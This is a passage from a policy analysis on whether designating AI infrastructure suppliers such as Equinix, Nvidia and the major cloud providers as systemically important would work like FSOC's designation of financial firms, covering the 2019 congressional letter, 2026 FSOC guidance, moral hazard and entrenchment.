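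A colocation building where hundreds of networks connect is in much the same position. If Equinix sold it to escape designation, the building would matter just as much to its tenants, but its new owner might not be designated. Designating the building itself would prevent this, because the status would stay with it after a sale. Equinix's ordinary buildings are more like GE Capital's loans, since a tenant that mainly needs space and power can use another company's site.

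Nvidia resembles GE Capital in that rivals could gradually supply more chips if it sold fewer. But the risk from its updates comes from chips it has already sold. Even if Nvidia halved its sales, its drivers would still run on millions of machines for years. Selling a division would rid Nvidia of that risk only if the buyer took over the drivers, and the buyer would then carry the risk. On updates, Nvidia is therefore closer to a clearing house, except that customers don't need it to operate continuously.

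### The 2019 request to designate cloud providers

Two members of Congress, Nydia Velázquez and Katie Porter, asked the council in August 2019 to designate AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as financial market utilities. They wrote after a former Amazon employee stole the data of about 106 million people from Capital One, a bank that stored it with AWS.

The theft was a weak basis for Velázquez and Porter's request, because AWS's service had not failed and they acknowledged that Capital One's own error had made the theft possible. Their argument about substitutability was stronger. Bank of America planned to run 80% of its technology on virtual systems and the public cloud, and could not have moved quickly to AWS if Microsoft had failed. The three providers together held 57% of the cloud market.

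They also described how little oversight there was. When Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon site in Virginia in April 2019, an Amazon employee accompanied them. The examiners could read certain documents on Amazon's laptops but could not take anything away.

The main legal difficulty was that cloud companies do not clear or settle transactions themselves, as Velázquez and Porter conceded. They argued that banks could not do so without the cloud. This is true, but banks also depend on electricity and telephone lines. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Regulators to Treat Cloud Services as Players* (2019) noted that the council had no obligation to act on the letter. The council discussed the question that November and designated none of the three companies. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, later published a follow-up letter about AWS. European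 regulators have since gone further under DORA, a law written for technology suppliers.

### The council's rules in 2026

On 25 March 2026 the council voted unanimously to propose guidance that would make designation harder, replacing its 2023 guidance and largely restoring the 2019 version, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). The council would first try to deal with a risky activity wherever it occurred, and would designate a company only if that did not work. It would also have to show that the benefits justified the costs and assess how likely the company was to fall into financial distress, as the MetLife ruling required.

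American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that Jonathan Gould, who votes on the council as head of a bank regulator, worked on MetLife's case when he was a private lawyer. The council was still working on the final guidance in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), and does not appear to have adopted it since.

One part of the proposal would suit data centres. According to The MortgagePoint's *Treasury Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations* (2026), before designating a company, the council would tell it what it or its regulators could do to remove the threat, and allow time to do it. CISA could use the same method with Equinix, for example by asking it to warn tenants of a cooling fault within minutes and to help them test their backups. If Equinix agreed, customers would be safer without a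 long legal dispute. However, Equinix would have less reason to agree than a company facing the council, because designation by CISA brings few burdens for a company to avoid.

Regulating activities before designating individual firms also makes sense for cooling and backup power, where every large data-centre operator faces similar risks. It would work less well for Nvidia's updates, because a rule for all chip designers would mostly be aimed at one company.

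### Whether designation implies a rescue

Critics of designation worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the losses. If the government declares that a company's failure would harm the whole country, lenders may expect a rescue and charge it less to borrow. The company could then expand more recklessly than its rivals.

The four firms' experience gives this objection only limited support. AIG received more than $180 billion in public support during the financial crisis, before the council existed, so a government can rescue a firm it has never designated. The firms should also have wanted to keep the status if it had brought a valuable promise of rescue. Instead, MetLife challenged its designation in court and told the judge that it had hired advisers to study breaking up the company if the council designated it (MetLife, 2016).

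That evidence is less reassuring for infrastructure. The financial firms faced strict new rules along with any hope of rescue, and the rules may have mattered more to them. CISA's list imposes no limits on borrowing, so Nvidia or a data-centre company could gain from an implied guarantee and give up almost nothing. Some of the help for payment and clearing utilities is explicit, because the Dodd-Frank Act allows the Federal Reserve to lend to them in unusual or exigent circumstances.

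A dispute in November 2025 suggests the concern is realistic. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said a federal "backstop" could help the company finance its enormous purchases of computing power. After criticism, she said she had chosen the wrong word, and chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout, reasoning that if one leading AI developer failed, others would take its place.

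OpenAI had no special status when Friar spoke, so designation did not prompt the idea. But Sacks could refuse easily because he could say that OpenAI was replaceable. A government that had designated OpenAI, or the owner of its data centres, would already have said that the designated company was not replaceable.

The best reply is to protect the service and let the owners lose their money. The Federal Reserve's rules require designated firms to plan for being wound up. A data-centre operator could prepare a similar plan, showing who would pay for electricity and staff while a court found a buyer. The government could also state in the designation that it does not guarantee the company's debts. Lenders might doubt that in a crisis, but a workable plan would give them less reason to.

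### Whether designation entrenches large firms

Designation seems to have put the four financial firms at a disadvantage, contrary to the related objection that it helps the biggest companies stay dominant. The firms complained that rivals without the status had an unfair advantage. Prudential put its extra compliance costs at $135 million a year, which was only about 0.02% of its $832 billion in assets, but its competitors did not have to pay them. Three of the four firms shrank. Prudential grew, though nothing suggests that designation was the reason.

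The council must also review each designation every year and can end it by a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury secretary. After the council released GE Capital, Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew called designation "a two-way process", as *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital* reports. NSM-22 does not set out a comparable review and removal procedure for CISA's list.

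Entrenchment is a greater risk for AI suppliers, because US infrastructure policy offers designated companies help and imposes few duties. Classified warnings about hackers would do little harm to competition, but priority for scarce parts would do much more. If Nvidia's status put it ahead of AMD for high-bandwidth memory, the government would strengthen the dominance that made Nvidia critical. It could avoid this by giving priority to essential users, such as hospitals, and letting them choose whose chips to buy.
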